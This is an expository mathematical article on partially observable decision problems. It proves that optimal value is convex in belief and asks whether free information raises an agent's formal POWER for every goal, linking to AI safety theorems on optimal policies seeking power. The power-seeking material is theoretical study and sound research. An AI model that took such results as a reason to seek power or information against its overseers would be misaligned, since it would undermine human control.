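# Convexity of optimal value in belief, and whether gaining information raises an agent's formal power for every goal

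## Background: hidden states, beliefs, formal power and the question to be settled

Many decisions depend on facts that the decision-maker cannot see. A doctor chooses a treatment without being sure which disease the patient has, and a robot crosses a building with a camera that shows one room at a time. Researchers model such situations as partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), in which the agent's actions affect a state that it learns about only through observations. A well-known result about POMDPs is that the best reward an agent can expect is a convex function of its belief about the hidden state, meaning that a straight line between any two points on the graph of value against belief never falls below the graph. Free information therefore cannot, on average, leave a rational agent worse off.

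A second line of work comes from AI safety research. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) defined a numerical measure called POWER, which is roughly how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible goals. They proved that in many environments the best behaviour for most goals leads towards states with higher POWER. Their proofs assume that the agent always sees which state it is in. The question connecting the two lines of work is whether gaining information raises an agent's POWER, and whether it helps every goal, nearly every goal, or only the average.

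### Hidden states and beliefs

In a Markov decision process (MDP), the agent sees the current state at every step before it acts. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition model $P(s'|s,a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each state.

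Lecture notes from MIT (2026) introduce a POMDP as an MDP with an added observation process. This process consists of a set of possible observations and a model $P(o|a,s')$, the probability of observing $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$. The agent sees $o$ instead of $s'$ and must infer from $o$ what the state probably is.

Its working answer is a belief $b$, a probability distribution over the hidden states. After taking action $a$ and observing $o$, the agent revises the belief by Bayes' rule. In the form that Bernstein, Amato and colleagues (2014), in *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, give it, the new belief is

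$$b'(s') = \frac{P(o|a,s')\,\sum_s P(s'|s,a)\,b(s)}{P(o|b,a)}.$$

The sum in the numerator applies the transition model to the old belief, which gives the probability of each new state before the agent observes $o$. The factor in front weights each new state by how likely $o$ is there. The denominator is the total probability of seeing $o$, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

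Suppose a fair coin lies under a cup, and a sensor reports its face correctly four times in five. If the sensor reports heads, the weight on heads is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and the weight on tails is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the belief in heads rises to 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. A report of tails lowers it to 0.2. Each report comes half the time, so these two beliefs, called posteriors, average to 0.5, the agent's prior belief. The posteriors average to the prior for any observation that leaves the world unchanged, and most of the later arguments depend on this.

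Once the agent has updated its belief, it can forget the observations. The belief is a sufficient statistic for the history, so nothing else in the record would help the agent choose better. Bernstein and colleagues credit Åström with proving this in 1965. We can therefore rewrite a POMDP as a fully observed problem whose states are beliefs, called the belief MDP in the literature and the "belief process" here. The actions stay the same. From belief $b$, action $a$ leads to the updated belief for observation $o$ with probability $P(o|b,a)$, and the reward for being at $b$ is the expected reward, $R(b) = \sum_s b(s)R(s)$.

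This rewriting makes the problem clearer. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015) note in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* that it brings no computational advantage but suggests that known results about MDPs also apply to the belief process. However, theorems that require finitely many states do not carry over directly, because even a POMDP with two hidden states has infinitely many beliefs, one for each number between 0 and 1. The reward $R(b)$ must also be the expectation of rewards on hidden states, so most ways of assigning numbers to beliefs do not correspond to any goal about the world.

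Everything here concerns a single agent. With several agents, each would need beliefs about what the others have observed and believe, and Bernstein and colleagues remark that it is then unclear how to define a belief state.

### Goals, optimal value and POWER

A goal, for present purposes, is a reward function $R$ over the hidden states. It says how much the agent gets for each step spent in each state. The discount rate $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less: a reward $t$ steps away counts $\gamma^t$ times its face value. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The optimal value of a state is the largest expected discounted reward that any policy earns from it:

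$$V^*_R(s,\gamma) = \max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t)\;\Big|\; s_0 = s,\ \pi\Big].$$

Turner and colleagues split this quantity into two parts. Each policy has a visit distribution, a vector of the discounted time the policy spends in each state. The policy's value is the dot product of that vector with the reward vector. The visit distributions available from a state describe what the agent can bring about, and the rewards describe what it wants.

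To measure ability without fixing what the agent wants, they average over goals. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be a probability distribution over reward functions. The average optimal value is

$$V^*_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)\big].$$

This has two defects as a measure of power. It includes the reward for the state the agent already occupies, over which it has no control, and it tends to grow without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. POWER subtracts the present reward and rescales the rest:

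$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

The result can be read as a reward per step. Suppose rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. A terminal state, which the agent can never leave, has POWER 1/2, the average of one such reward. A state where the agent can stay, or from which it can move to one other state and stay there, has POWER 2/3, because the agent can pick the better of two rewards. Turner and colleagues also work out an intermediate case, in which the agent can stay put or visit a neighbouring state but must come straight back. POWER is then $(2/3 + \gamma/2)/(1+\gamma)$, or about 0.59 when $\gamma$ is 0.9. Being able to visit the neighbour raises POWER above 1/2, but by less than being able to stay there would.

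The natural extension to a POMDP replaces the state $s$ with a belief $b$ and the reward $R(s)$ with the expected reward $R(b)$, and takes the maximum over policies that use only what the agent has observed.

POWER is a mean over goals, so an action that leads to a state with higher POWER may not be optimal for most goals. Turner and colleagues give an example with uniform rewards in which going north leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with POWER 2/3. Yet going north is optimal with probability only 1/3, because it keeps more destinations open but is a detour for most goals. An observation can likewise raise POWER substantially while making no difference to many goals, so we need to check separately whether it raises POWER and how many goals it helps.

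### What the power-seeking theorems claim

The theorems concern which actions are optimal for most goals, where "most" has a technical meaning. Shuffling which state gets which reward produces the different versions of a goal. A statement is true for most goals if, for every goal, it holds for at least half of the versions, not counting ties. In this sense, Turner and colleagues prove that a state has at least as much POWER as another when its options include a relabelled copy of the other's. Under some further conditions, optimal policies tend to choose the action that keeps more options open. When the agent cares only about its long-run average reward, optimal policies tend to avoid a single terminal state if other resting places are available. In their Pac-Man example, one move takes the player into a ghost and a single "game over" state, while the others leave thousands of possible futures,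 so staying alive is optimal for most reward functions on the game's states.

All of this is proved for finite MDPs. In the Pac-Man model, for example, the agent sees the whole maze and every ghost. Turner and colleagues write that most real-world tasks are partially observable, that they expect their key conclusions to generalise, and that they leave partial observability to future work. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) also note that the real world is not fully observable and that trained agents need not be optimal. They drop the optimality assumption and require only that a decision procedure be retargetable, meaning that permuting its parameters can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Their result covers a considerably wider class of agents, but it concerns which outcomes an agent picks across its parameter settings,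 not the value of a belief.

Researchers also dispute whether results of this kind predict what any real system will do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that something would help achieve a wide range of goals from the claim that a wide range of agents would pursue it. He points out that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Turner has become sceptical for a different reason. In a note added in 2023 to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his informal introduction to the theory, he called the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward does in training. Neither objection affects the mathematics.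 The questions about information below also concern what would help a goal, so answering yes to any of them would not show that an agent will seek information.

### The two-door problem

One small problem is enough to check most of the claims by hand. An agent stands before two doors. Someone has tossed a fair coin and hidden it. If the coin shows heads, the left door leads to outcome $x$ and the right door to outcome $y$; if it shows tails, the outcomes are swapped. Each outcome is a terminal state, where the agent stays and collects that outcome's reward at every step. The POMDP has four hidden states: at the doors with heads, at the doors with tails, $x$, and $y$. The rewards $r_x$ and $r_y$ are drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. The reward for standing at the doors does not matter, since POWER subtracts it. The discount rate drops out because POWER's rescaling reduces the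 value of receiving $r_x$ at every step forever to $r_x$.

In the first case, the agent chooses a door without seeing the coin. Either door gives $x$ half the time and $y$ half the time, so for any goal the agent's value is $(r_x + r_y)/2$, which averages 1/2 over goals. An agent stuck with one outcome also averages 1/2, so two doors that the agent cannot tell apart give it no more POWER than a terminal state.

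If the agent sees the coin, it can reach whichever outcome it prefers, so its value is the larger of $r_x$ and $r_y$. The chance that both rewards fall below $t$ is $t^2$, so the larger one has density $2t$ and mean $\int_0^1 2t^2\,dt = 2/3$. Seeing the coin raises the average value by 1/6.

The fully observed theory gives 2/3 in both cases because it assigns POWER to states, and an agent that knew its state could get the better outcome in either of the two states at the doors. This value is too high for an agent that cannot see the coin.

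Turner and colleagues noticed a similar difficulty. They observe that under some policy you pick the winning lottery ticket, but that it seems wrong to say you have the power to win. They therefore replace the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows about. Their example has five final states, two of which the agent is extremely unlikely to discover by trial and error. With uniform rewards, the agent's POWER is 1/2 while it acts at random, 3/4 once it can reach three of the final states, and 5/6 when it can reach all five. That agent improves by learning how its environment works. The agent at the doors already knows this and lacks only one fact about the present state. It acts optimally on what it knows, so for this kind of ignorance the belief process needs no substitute for the optimal policy.

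The two-door problem resembles the tiger problem, a textbook problem that course slides from Brown University (2024) use as an example. A tiger is behind one door and a prize behind the other, the agent does not know which is which, and listening gives a noisy hint. The sensible plan is to listen until confident and then open a door. The goal is fixed in that problem, whereas here it varies, and the question is for how many goals the agent gains.

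### The claims to test

Call an observation free if it costs nothing, changes nothing in the world, and arrives before the agent acts. Suppose it takes the value $o$ with probability $P(o)$ and moves the agent from belief $b$ to the posterior $b_o$. People who say that information gives an agent power may mean any of these:

1. The no-loss claim. For every goal $R$, the expected value after the observation is at least the value without it: $\sum_o P(o)\,V^*_R(b_o) \ge V^*_R(b)$.
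2. The strict-gain claim. That inequality is strict for nearly all goals, so that the goals which gain nothing have probability zero under $\mathcal{D}$.
3. The average claim. The inequality is strict after averaging over goals: $\sum_o P(o)\,V^*_{\mathcal{D}}(b_o) > V^*_{\mathcal{D}}(b)$. Since the posteriors average to $b$, the expected reward for the present state is the same on both sides, and the claim is true of POWER exactly when it is true of average optimal value.

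In the two-door problem all three are true. The optimal value for a goal with $r_x = 0.9$ and $r_y = 0.2$ rises from 0.55 to 0.9 when the agent sees the coin. For a goal that gives both outcomes 0.6, the optimal value is 0.6 either way, but exact ties have probability zero.

Suppose a third door always leads to an outcome $z$, with its own uniform reward. Still no goal loses from seeing the coin, but the strict-gain claim fails, because a third of all goals rank $z$ highest and for them the coin is irrelevant. The average still rises, from 31/48 (about 0.65) to 3/4. In general, the average claim follows from the no-loss claim together with a gain for some share of goals, however small. The average claim does not imply the no-loss claim, since an average can rise while some goals lose. If the no-loss claim is true, that cannot happen with a free observation, but it can happen once observing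 carries a penalty in reward.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, draws closely related distinctions in terms of lotteries, which are probability distributions over final outcomes. He counts information among the ways to gain power, and argues that free information never shrinks the set of lotteries open to an agent, because the agent can always act as if it had learned nothing. He proves that when one set of lotteries strictly includes another, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the larger, and is almost certain to if the smaller set lies wholly in the interior of the larger. With three doors, the set of lotteries open to an agent that sees the coin strictly includes the set open to one that doesn't, but the smaller set doesn't lie wholly in the interior of the larger. The lottery "certainly $z$" is a corner of the space of lotteries,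 and no information improves on it for a goal that ranks $z$ first. If indifferent agents choose either option with equal probability, as Tarsney assumes, 5/6 of agents with random goals would choose to look.

The first three claims compare a belief with the whole spread of posteriors that might replace it. The fourth, the sharpness claim, compares two single beliefs and holds that the sharper one has more POWER. This can fail because some news is bad. Change the two-door problem so that under heads the left door leads to $x$ and the right to $y$, while under tails both lead to $x$. An agent certain of tails has POWER 1/2. An agent that thinks heads and tails equally likely has POWER 7/12, since the right door might still lead to $y$. If this second agent becomes certain of tails, its POWER falls by 1/12, even though it now knows more. Certainty of heads would have raised its POWER to 2/3.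 The average of 2/3 and 1/2 is 7/12, so here the observation leaves POWER unchanged on average.

### The order of the work

To decide which of these claims is true of a given problem, we first take one goal and compute its optimal value at every belief, which is where convexity arises. We then check the effect of a free observation on each goal in turn, and only after that average over goals to get the POWER of a belief. We can then compare sources of information, since one sensor may be better than another for every goal or only for some. Finally, we consider observations that aren't free. Tarsney is surely right that real information is almost never free, and an observation that takes time or removes an option can lower the optimal value for some goals.

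Two questions remain, and both depend on how the problem is set up. The first is whether goals are about states, observations, whole histories or beliefs. This choice can change whether gaining information raises formal power for every goal. The second, which Turner and colleagues left open, is whether a theorem proved for visible states still holds when the states are hidden. *POMDP definition*, a set of unsigned notes, attempts an answer for a single problem with nine states and an agent that observes nothing. The general case needs the earlier steps first, because the theorem has to be restated for beliefs before anyone can test it.

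## Working out optimal value as a function of belief, and why it is convex

For a fixed goal $R$, we could find the optimal value in a fully observed problem by filling in a table with one number per state. We can't do this for beliefs, because there are infinitely many of them. Instead, we compute the values of plans, since the agent has only finitely many plans when the number of moves left is fixed.

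### Conditional plans and alpha-vectors

A conditional plan of depth $n$ consists of a first action and, for each observation that might follow, a plan of depth $n-1$ to carry on with. Drawn on paper it is a tree, which is why Bernstein and colleagues call it a policy tree. The plan makes no reference to the agent's belief. From any given hidden state $s$ it therefore earns a definite expected reward, and the list of these numbers, one per hidden state, is the plan's alpha-vector. If plan $p$ begins with action $a$ and continues with plan $p_o$ after observation $o$, then

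$$\alpha_p(s) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a) \sum_o P(o|a,s')\,\alpha_{p_o}(s').$$

An agent with belief $b$ is in state $s$ with probability $b(s)$, so the plan is worth $\sum_s b(s)\alpha_p(s)$ to it, the dot product $\alpha_p \cdot b$. As a function of the belief this is a straight line, or a flat plane when there are more than two hidden states. The agent picks the plan that is worth most:

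$$V_n(b) = \max_p \; \alpha_p \cdot b.$$

Hauskrecht (2000), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, describes the construction in a form that a computer can run:

1. Start with the reward vector $R$, which gives the value with no moves left.
2. For every action, and every way of assigning one existing vector to each possible observation, build a new vector with the formula above.
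3. Throw out duplicates and any vector that is not the largest at some belief.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the vectors cover $n$ moves. To act at belief $b$, find the vector with the largest dot product and take the action that its plan starts with.

### The two-door problem in numbers

Let outcome $x$ be worth 1 per step and $y$ worth 0, and let $b$ be the probability that the coin shows heads. As before, we measure value as reward per step, so reaching $x$ at once counts as 1. The plan "open left" has the vector $(1, 0)$ over heads and tails, and "open right" has $(0, 1)$. The optimal value is therefore $\max(b,\, 1-b)$. Its graph is a V with height 1 at both ends, where the agent is certain, and 1/2 in the middle.

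Any other goal gives a V of a different depth. With rewards $r_x$ and $r_y$ the two lines are $b r_x + (1-b) r_y$ and $(1-b) r_x + b r_y$, and the larger of them is

$$\frac{r_x + r_y}{2} + |r_x - r_y|\,\Big|b - \tfrac12\Big|.$$

A goal that barely distinguishes the outcomes has a nearly flat graph.

These plans have no branches, because the agent learns nothing before it chooses. Suppose it can also read the sensor from the earlier example, which reports the coin correctly four times in five. Reading takes one step, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ any reward that follows is worth nine tenths as much. If the agent can read at most once, it has six plans.

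| Plan | Value if heads | Value if tails | Where it is best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open left | 1 | 0 | $b$ above 0.72 |
| Open right | 0 | 1 | $b$ below 0.28 |
| Read, then follow the report | 0.72 | 0.72 | $b$ between 0.28 and 0.72 |
| Read, then open left regardless | 0.9 | 0 | nowhere |
| Read, then open right regardless | 0 | 0.9 | nowhere |
| Read, then do the opposite of the report | 0.18 | 0.18 | nowhere |

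The value is now $\max(b,\, 1-b,\, 0.72)$, whose graph is a V with its point cut off. Allowing a second reading adds more corners. One new plan is to read once and open left if the report is heads. If the report is tails, the agent reads again and follows the second report. This plan is worth about 0.85 under heads and 0.52 under tails. At $b = 0.7$ it is worth about 0.75, more than the 0.72 from a single reading or the 0.70 from opening left at once.

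Useless plans are not always as easy to spot as they are in this table. Bernstein and colleagues describe the standard test, a linear programme that searches for the belief at which a vector beats all the others by the widest margin. If that margin is not positive, the vector can be removed. Equivalently, a vector is useless when some weighted average of the others is at least as high in every hidden state. For example, a sensor that is right only 55% of the time would make "read, then follow the report" worth 0.495 under both heads and tails. Neither door alone is worth that much in both states, but the average of the two door vectors is $(0.5, 0.5)$, so at every belief one of the doors is better than reading.

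### Two proofs of convexity

Convexity follows almost at once from the formula for $V_n$. Take any two beliefs $b_1$ and $b_2$ and a mixture $b = \lambda b_1 + (1-\lambda) b_2$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Let $p$ be the best plan at $b$. Its value is linear, so

$$V_n(b) = \lambda\, \alpha_p\cdot b_1 + (1-\lambda)\,\alpha_p \cdot b_2 \;\le\; \lambda V_n(b_1) + (1-\lambda) V_n(b_2).$$

The inequality holds because the plan $p$ is available at both $b_1$ and $b_2$, but may not be the best at either.

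An agent with a mixed belief must use one plan, whereas an agent that held one of the separate beliefs could use the best plan for that belief. At the two doors, an agent sure of heads opens left and an agent sure of tails opens right, and both get 1. An agent that thinks heads and tails equally likely must open the same door in both cases, and gets 1/2. The gap between the two sides of the inequality is the value lost by using the shared plan at $b_1$ and at $b_2$ instead of the best plan for each, weighted by $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$. When one plan is best at both beliefs, nothing is lost. For example, the left door is best when the probability of heads is 0.7 or 0.9, and the value at 0.8 is the average of the values at 0.7 and 0.9. Extended to any number of beliefs, the inequality is Jensen's inequality, which is why free observations are harmless.

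The other proof never lists plans. It works by induction on the Bellman equation, which expresses the value with $n+1$ moves left in terms of the value with $n$:

$$V_{n+1}(b) = R\cdot b + \gamma \max_a \sum_o P(o|b,a)\, V_n(b_{a,o}),$$

where $b_{a,o}$ is the updated belief after action $a$ and observation $o$. With no moves left the value is $R \cdot b$, which is linear and so convex. Now suppose that $V_n$ is convex, and mix $b_1$ and $b_2$ as before. Fix an action and an observation. Write $P_1$, $P_2$ and $P$ for the probability of the observation under $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b$, and $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q$ for the updated beliefs. The numerator of Bayes' rule is linear in the old belief, so

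$$P = \lambda P_1 + (1-\lambda) P_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad q = \frac{\lambda P_1 q_1 + (1-\lambda) P_2 q_2}{P}.$$

The new belief $q$ is thus a weighted average of $q_1$ and $q_2$. Since $V_n$ is convex, $V_n(q)$ is at most the same weighted average of $V_n(q_1)$ and $V_n(q_2)$. Multiplying through by $P$ gives

$$P\,V_n(q) \le \lambda P_1 V_n(q_1) + (1-\lambda) P_2 V_n(q_2).$$

The $P$ in the denominator cancels, which shows that each term of the sum over observations is convex in $b$. Adding convex functions, multiplying by $\gamma$, adding a linear function and taking the maximum all preserve convexity, so $V_{n+1}$ is convex too.

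Krishnamurthy (2015), in *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes*, uses the same cancellation to prove something stronger. If $V_n$ is the maximum of finitely many linear functions, so is $V_{n+1}$. That version needs a finite set of observations. The argument above does not, and it works from any convex starting function. (Krishnamurthy minimises cost instead of maximising reward, so his value functions are concave. Changing the sign turns one into the other.)

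### When there is no last move

Optimal value, as defined earlier, counts rewards over infinitely many steps, while $V_n$ counts them only up to step $n$. If no reward exceeds 1 in size, the two differ by at most $\gamma^{n+1}/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, values can be as high as 10, and 43 updates bring $V_n$ within 0.1 of the optimal value at every belief. In practice one can also stop once the updates change the value very little. Hauskrecht gives the rule that if the last update changed the value by at most $\epsilon$ at any belief, the result is within $\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of the optimum, which is $9\epsilon$ when $\gamma = 0.9$.

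The limit of the $V_n$ is also convex, because the convexity inequality holds for every $V_n$ and a $\le$ inequality still holds in the limit when both sides converge.

As Hauskrecht warns, the infinite-horizon value function may not be piecewise linear. Each $V_n$ has finitely many linear pieces, but their number can grow with $n$, and the limit may have infinitely many corners or curve smoothly. Bernstein and colleagues add that a piecewise linear convex function can still approximate the limit as closely as one likes. In some problems the limit is itself piecewise linear. For example, nothing the agent does after the first move matters in the two-door problem, so the value function has two linear pieces however long the horizon. More generally, Sondik (1978), in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over the Infinite Horizon*, identified a class of policies, which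 he called finitely transient, whose cost functions are piecewise linear.

Discounting makes the limit easy, but convexity holds without it. *Verification of indefinite-horizon POMDPs* (Bork, Junges and colleagues, 2020) considers the highest probability with which any policy can ever reach a set of bad states, with no time limit or discount. It proves that this probability is also convex in the belief for every POMDP, again using sums, maxima and a limit. No algorithm can decide for every POMDP whether the probability stays below a given threshold, so the paper uses convexity to bound it from above. The value at a belief is at most the average, weighted by the belief, of the values when the current state is known, and each of those is at most what an agent that always sees the state could achieve. The bound can be loose. In the paper's nine-state example, a policy that sees the state reaches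 the bad states with certainty, while policies that rely on observations can achieve a probability of 0.65 but not 0.7.

### What the proofs rely on

Both proofs draw on four assumptions, and a variant of the two-door problem breaks convexity when any one of them goes.

The proof assumes that the reward at a belief is the average of the rewards on hidden states, weighted by the belief. If the agent is instead rewarded for being unsure, say by $1 - |2b-1|$ per step, the value with no moves left is already concave rather than convex, so the base case of the induction fails. The proof still works if rewards are convex in the belief, which matters when goals may concern beliefs.

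The dynamics must also be fixed, meaning that transitions, observations and available actions depend on the hidden state and not on the agent's belief about it. If a guard could read the agent's mind and locked both doors whenever the agent was certain of the coin, the value would be 0 at $b = 0$ and $b = 1$ but still 1/2 at $b = 1/2$, which is not convex. The plan "open left" would no longer have an alpha-vector, because its payoff under heads would change with the belief. Bork and colleagues avoid a mild version of this problem by requiring that states which look alike offer the same actions. Similarly, Hauskrecht notes that when observations or actions are delayed, a belief about the current state is no longer a sufficient summary of the past.

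Bayesian updating makes $q$ an average of $q_1$ and $q_2$ with the right weights. Suppose the agent reads the 80% sensor for free but takes "heads" as evidence for tails and vice versa, then opens whichever door its mistaken belief favours. At $b = 0.75$ the report sways it, so it does the opposite of what the sensor suggests and gets $x$ only one time in five. At $b = 0.875$ its prior outweighs the report, so it opens left anyway and its value is 0.875. At $b = 1$ its value is 1. The average of 0.2 and 1 is 0.6, which is below the value of 0.875 at the midpoint, so value is not convex in belief. The agent chooses the best door given its mistaken belief, so the failure comes entirely from the update.

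The last requirement is that the agent maximises. If someone who wanted the agent to fail chose the door, the value would be $\min(b, 1-b)$, an upside-down V. A poor decision rule can also break convexity. An agent that opens left unless it is more than 70% sure of tails gets 0.8 at $b = 0.2$ and 0.36 at $b = 0.36$, an average of 0.58, but it gets 0.72 at the midpoint, $b = 0.28$. The inequality in the first proof needs $V_n(b_1)$ to be at least as large as the value of the shared plan. This fails at $b = 0.36$, where the agent gets 0.36 but opening right would have earned 0.64.

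### Where the result comes from

The idea of treating the belief as the state goes back to Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965). Its four-page sequel, *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information II* (1969), subtitled *The Convexity of the Lossfunction*, dealt with convexity on its own.

Convexity alone is not enough to compute the function, because a convex function over infinitely many beliefs may have no finite description. Hauskrecht credits Sondik's 1971 work with the missing step, a proof that an update turns one finite set of vectors into another. *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (Smallwood and Sondik, 1973) presents this result with an algorithm for any finite horizon and a worked example about machine maintenance. Sondik's 1978 paper addresses the discounted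 infinite horizon.

### How fast the set of vectors grows

The exact method is rarely practical. One update can turn a set of $|\Gamma|$ vectors into as many as $|A|\,|\Gamma|^{|O|}$ new ones, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $|O|$ the number of observations, because a plan may continue differently after each observation. With two actions and two observations, the count can grow from 1 to 2, 8, 128, 32,768 and then more than two billion after the fifth update. Hauskrecht gives the order of growth after $i$ updates as $|A|^{|O|^{i-1}}$, which keeps only the largest term in the exponent.

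Most of these vectors are usually not best at any belief, so pruning keeps the set small. In the table, three of the six can be pruned with the good sensor, and four could be with a poor one. Krishnamurthy points out, however, that in the worst case every vector is best at some belief and none can be pruned. He also cites the proof that solving a finite-horizon POMDP is PSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory. Nobody knows a fast algorithm for any of these problems.

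Convexity also helps approximate the value function. Krishnamurthy describes Lovejoy's method, which bounds it between two simpler functions. Keeping only some of the vectors gives a function that never exceeds the true value, since it is a maximum over fewer plans. Computing the value exactly at a few beliefs and joining the points with straight lines gives a function that never falls below the true value, since a convex graph does not rise above its chords. Later point-based methods keep the vectors that matter at beliefs the agent is likely to reach.

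### Building convexity into a neural network

Larger problems call for deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns to estimate value from experience. An ordinary network's estimate need not be convex in the belief. In *Convex Is Back*, Koutas, Hettegger and colleagues (2025) tested whether imposing convexity helps. Their network takes the belief as input and estimates the belief's value and the relative merit of each action in separate branches. They compared a plain version of this network with four modified ones.

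One modification guarantees convexity by using only activation functions that are convex and never decrease, and by keeping the weights after the first layer nonnegative during training. The other three leave the network unconstrained but add a penalty to the training loss whenever it violates convexity at randomly sampled beliefs. One checks that the value at a mixture of beliefs lies on or below the chord, one checks that the tangent at one belief lies on or below the value at another belief, and one checks the second derivative.

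The smaller of their two test problems was the tiger problem, with a reward of −100 for opening the tiger's door, 10 for opening the other door and −1 for listening. With one move left, its alpha-vectors are $(-100, 10)$, $(10, -100)$ and $(-1, -1)$, and the agent should open a door only when it puts the chance of a tiger behind it below 0.1. Over longer horizons, the threshold depends on how well the agent hears. Koutas and colleagues ran 200 training runs per method, each with its own settings, and counted how many found the optimal policy when the agents were trained with perfect hearing.

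| Method | Optimal agents out of 200 |
| --- | --- |
| No convexity imposed | 193 |
| Penalty, chord test | 183 |
| Penalty, tangent test | 178 |
| Penalty, second-derivative test | 69 |
| Convex by construction | 68 |

Imposing convexity did not make the tiger problem easier to learn, and the strictest version made it much harder. Koutas and colleagues suspect that correcting the weights after every step interferes with learning.

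The benefit appeared when they changed the sensor after training. An agent trained with perfect hearing is only ever completely uncertain or completely certain, so it gets no practice at the beliefs in between, where it would have to decide when to stop listening. When tested with hearing that was right 60%, 80% or 90% of the time, the plain agents did noticeably worse than the convex ones. Convexity probably explains the difference, because it limits the value estimates between the beliefs the agent has met. But this comparison includes only agents that had solved the original task, which leaves out about two thirds of the runs for the two methods at the bottom of the table. Agents trained with imperfect hearing did equally well on the other sensors whichever method they used.

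In the second, harder problem, a robot crosses a four-by-four grid containing four rocks, each good or bad, and checks them with a sensor that is less reliable at a distance. Koutas and colleagues could not guarantee convexity by construction, because value is convex in the belief about the rocks but not in the robot's position. They also ruled out using second derivatives, which took too long to compute. They trained each remaining method ten times with its best settings. After training with the usual sensor, both penalties beat the plain network on that sensor and on every other one they tried. After training with a sensor that is perfect up to a distance of one and useless beyond it, only the tangent penalty clearly beat the plain network. They recommend the tangent penalty, but say that their sampling-based penalties may scale poorly to problems with many hidden states.

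## Checking whether a free observation helps every goal

The no-loss claim follows from convexity in two lines. Suppose the free observation takes the value $o$ with probability $P(o|s)$ when the hidden state is $s$. The posterior is $b_o(s) = P(o|s)\,b(s)/P(o)$, and averaging the posteriors cancels the denominator:

$$\sum_o P(o)\,b_o(s) = \sum_o P(o|s)\,b(s) = b(s).$$

Since $V^*_R$ is convex, Jensen's inequality then gives

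$$\sum_o P(o)\,V^*_R(b_o) \;\ge\; V^*_R\Big(\sum_o P(o)\,b_o\Big) = V^*_R(b).$$

The argument assumes only that $R$ is a reward on hidden states, so it applies to every goal and requires no probability distribution over goals.

Suppose the agent at the two doors can read the 80% sensor for free. Starting from $b = 1/2$, its posterior is either 0.8 or 0.2, so by the formula for the two-door graph the gain is $0.3\,|r_x - r_y|$. For a goal with $r_x = 0.9$ and $r_y = 0.2$, the optimal value rises from 0.55 to 0.76. For a goal with $r_x = 0.6$ and $r_y = 0.5$, it rises by only 0.03.

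### Why an informed agent can do no worse

A second proof compares plans directly and makes no use of the graph. I. J. Good, a British statistician, published it in 1967 in a short note called *On the Principle of Total Evidence*, where he wanted to explain why a rational person should collect free evidence instead of ignoring it. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, reconstructs the argument. In the present notation, let $g(o,p) = P(o)\,\alpha_p\cdot b_o$ be the part of plan $p$'s expected reward that comes from the cases where the observation would be $o$. An agent that chooses without looking gets the left side below, and an agent that looks first gets the right side:

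$$\max_p \sum_o g(o,p) \;\le\; \sum_o \max_p g(o,p).$$

The inequality holds because the agent that looked can respond to every observation with the plan it would have chosen without looking, which gives an expected value equal to the left side. It switches to another plan only when that plan has a higher expected value given what it observed.

In the two-door example, with $x$ worth 1 and $y$ worth 0, the left side is 1/2, the expected value of either door, and the right side is 1, the value of choosing the better door in each case.

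Good's theorem had earlier versions. Skyrms reports that Frank Ramsey sketched one in two unpublished manuscript pages in the 1920s, and that Savage proved a form of the theorem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, identifies a neglected 1931 paper by Hosiasson as another forerunner.

Skyrms shows that the theorem also holds when the agent cannot put what it learned into words, provided it now trusts its future belief. For example, someone who glimpses the coin in bad light may come away 80% sure of heads without being able to state any evidence for it. Trusting that future belief means that, conditional on ending up 80% sure of heads, the agent now gives heads a probability of 80%. The posteriors then average to the present belief, so by Jensen's inequality the expected optimal value after the observation is at least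 the optimal value without it.

### When the gain is exactly zero

Let $p$ be a plan that is best at the present belief $b$. Since the posteriors average to $b$, the value of $p$ at $b$ is the average of its values at the posteriors. Subtracting gives an exact formula for the gain:

$$\sum_o P(o)\,V^*_R(b_o) - V^*_R(b) = \sum_o P(o)\,\big[V^*_R(b_o) - \alpha_p\cdot b_o\big].$$

Each bracket is the loss from sticking to $p$ after seeing $o$. No bracket is negative, so the sum is zero only if every bracket is zero, which requires $p$ to remain optimal after every observation that can occur. Conversely, if some plan is optimal at every posterior, the agent can follow it without looking, so the observation adds no value.

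De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, prove this equivalence for finitely many hidden states and very general sets of options. Their "confidence set" contains the beliefs at which every option that is optimal now would still be optimal. Free information has positive value exactly when it has some chance of moving the agent's belief outside that set.

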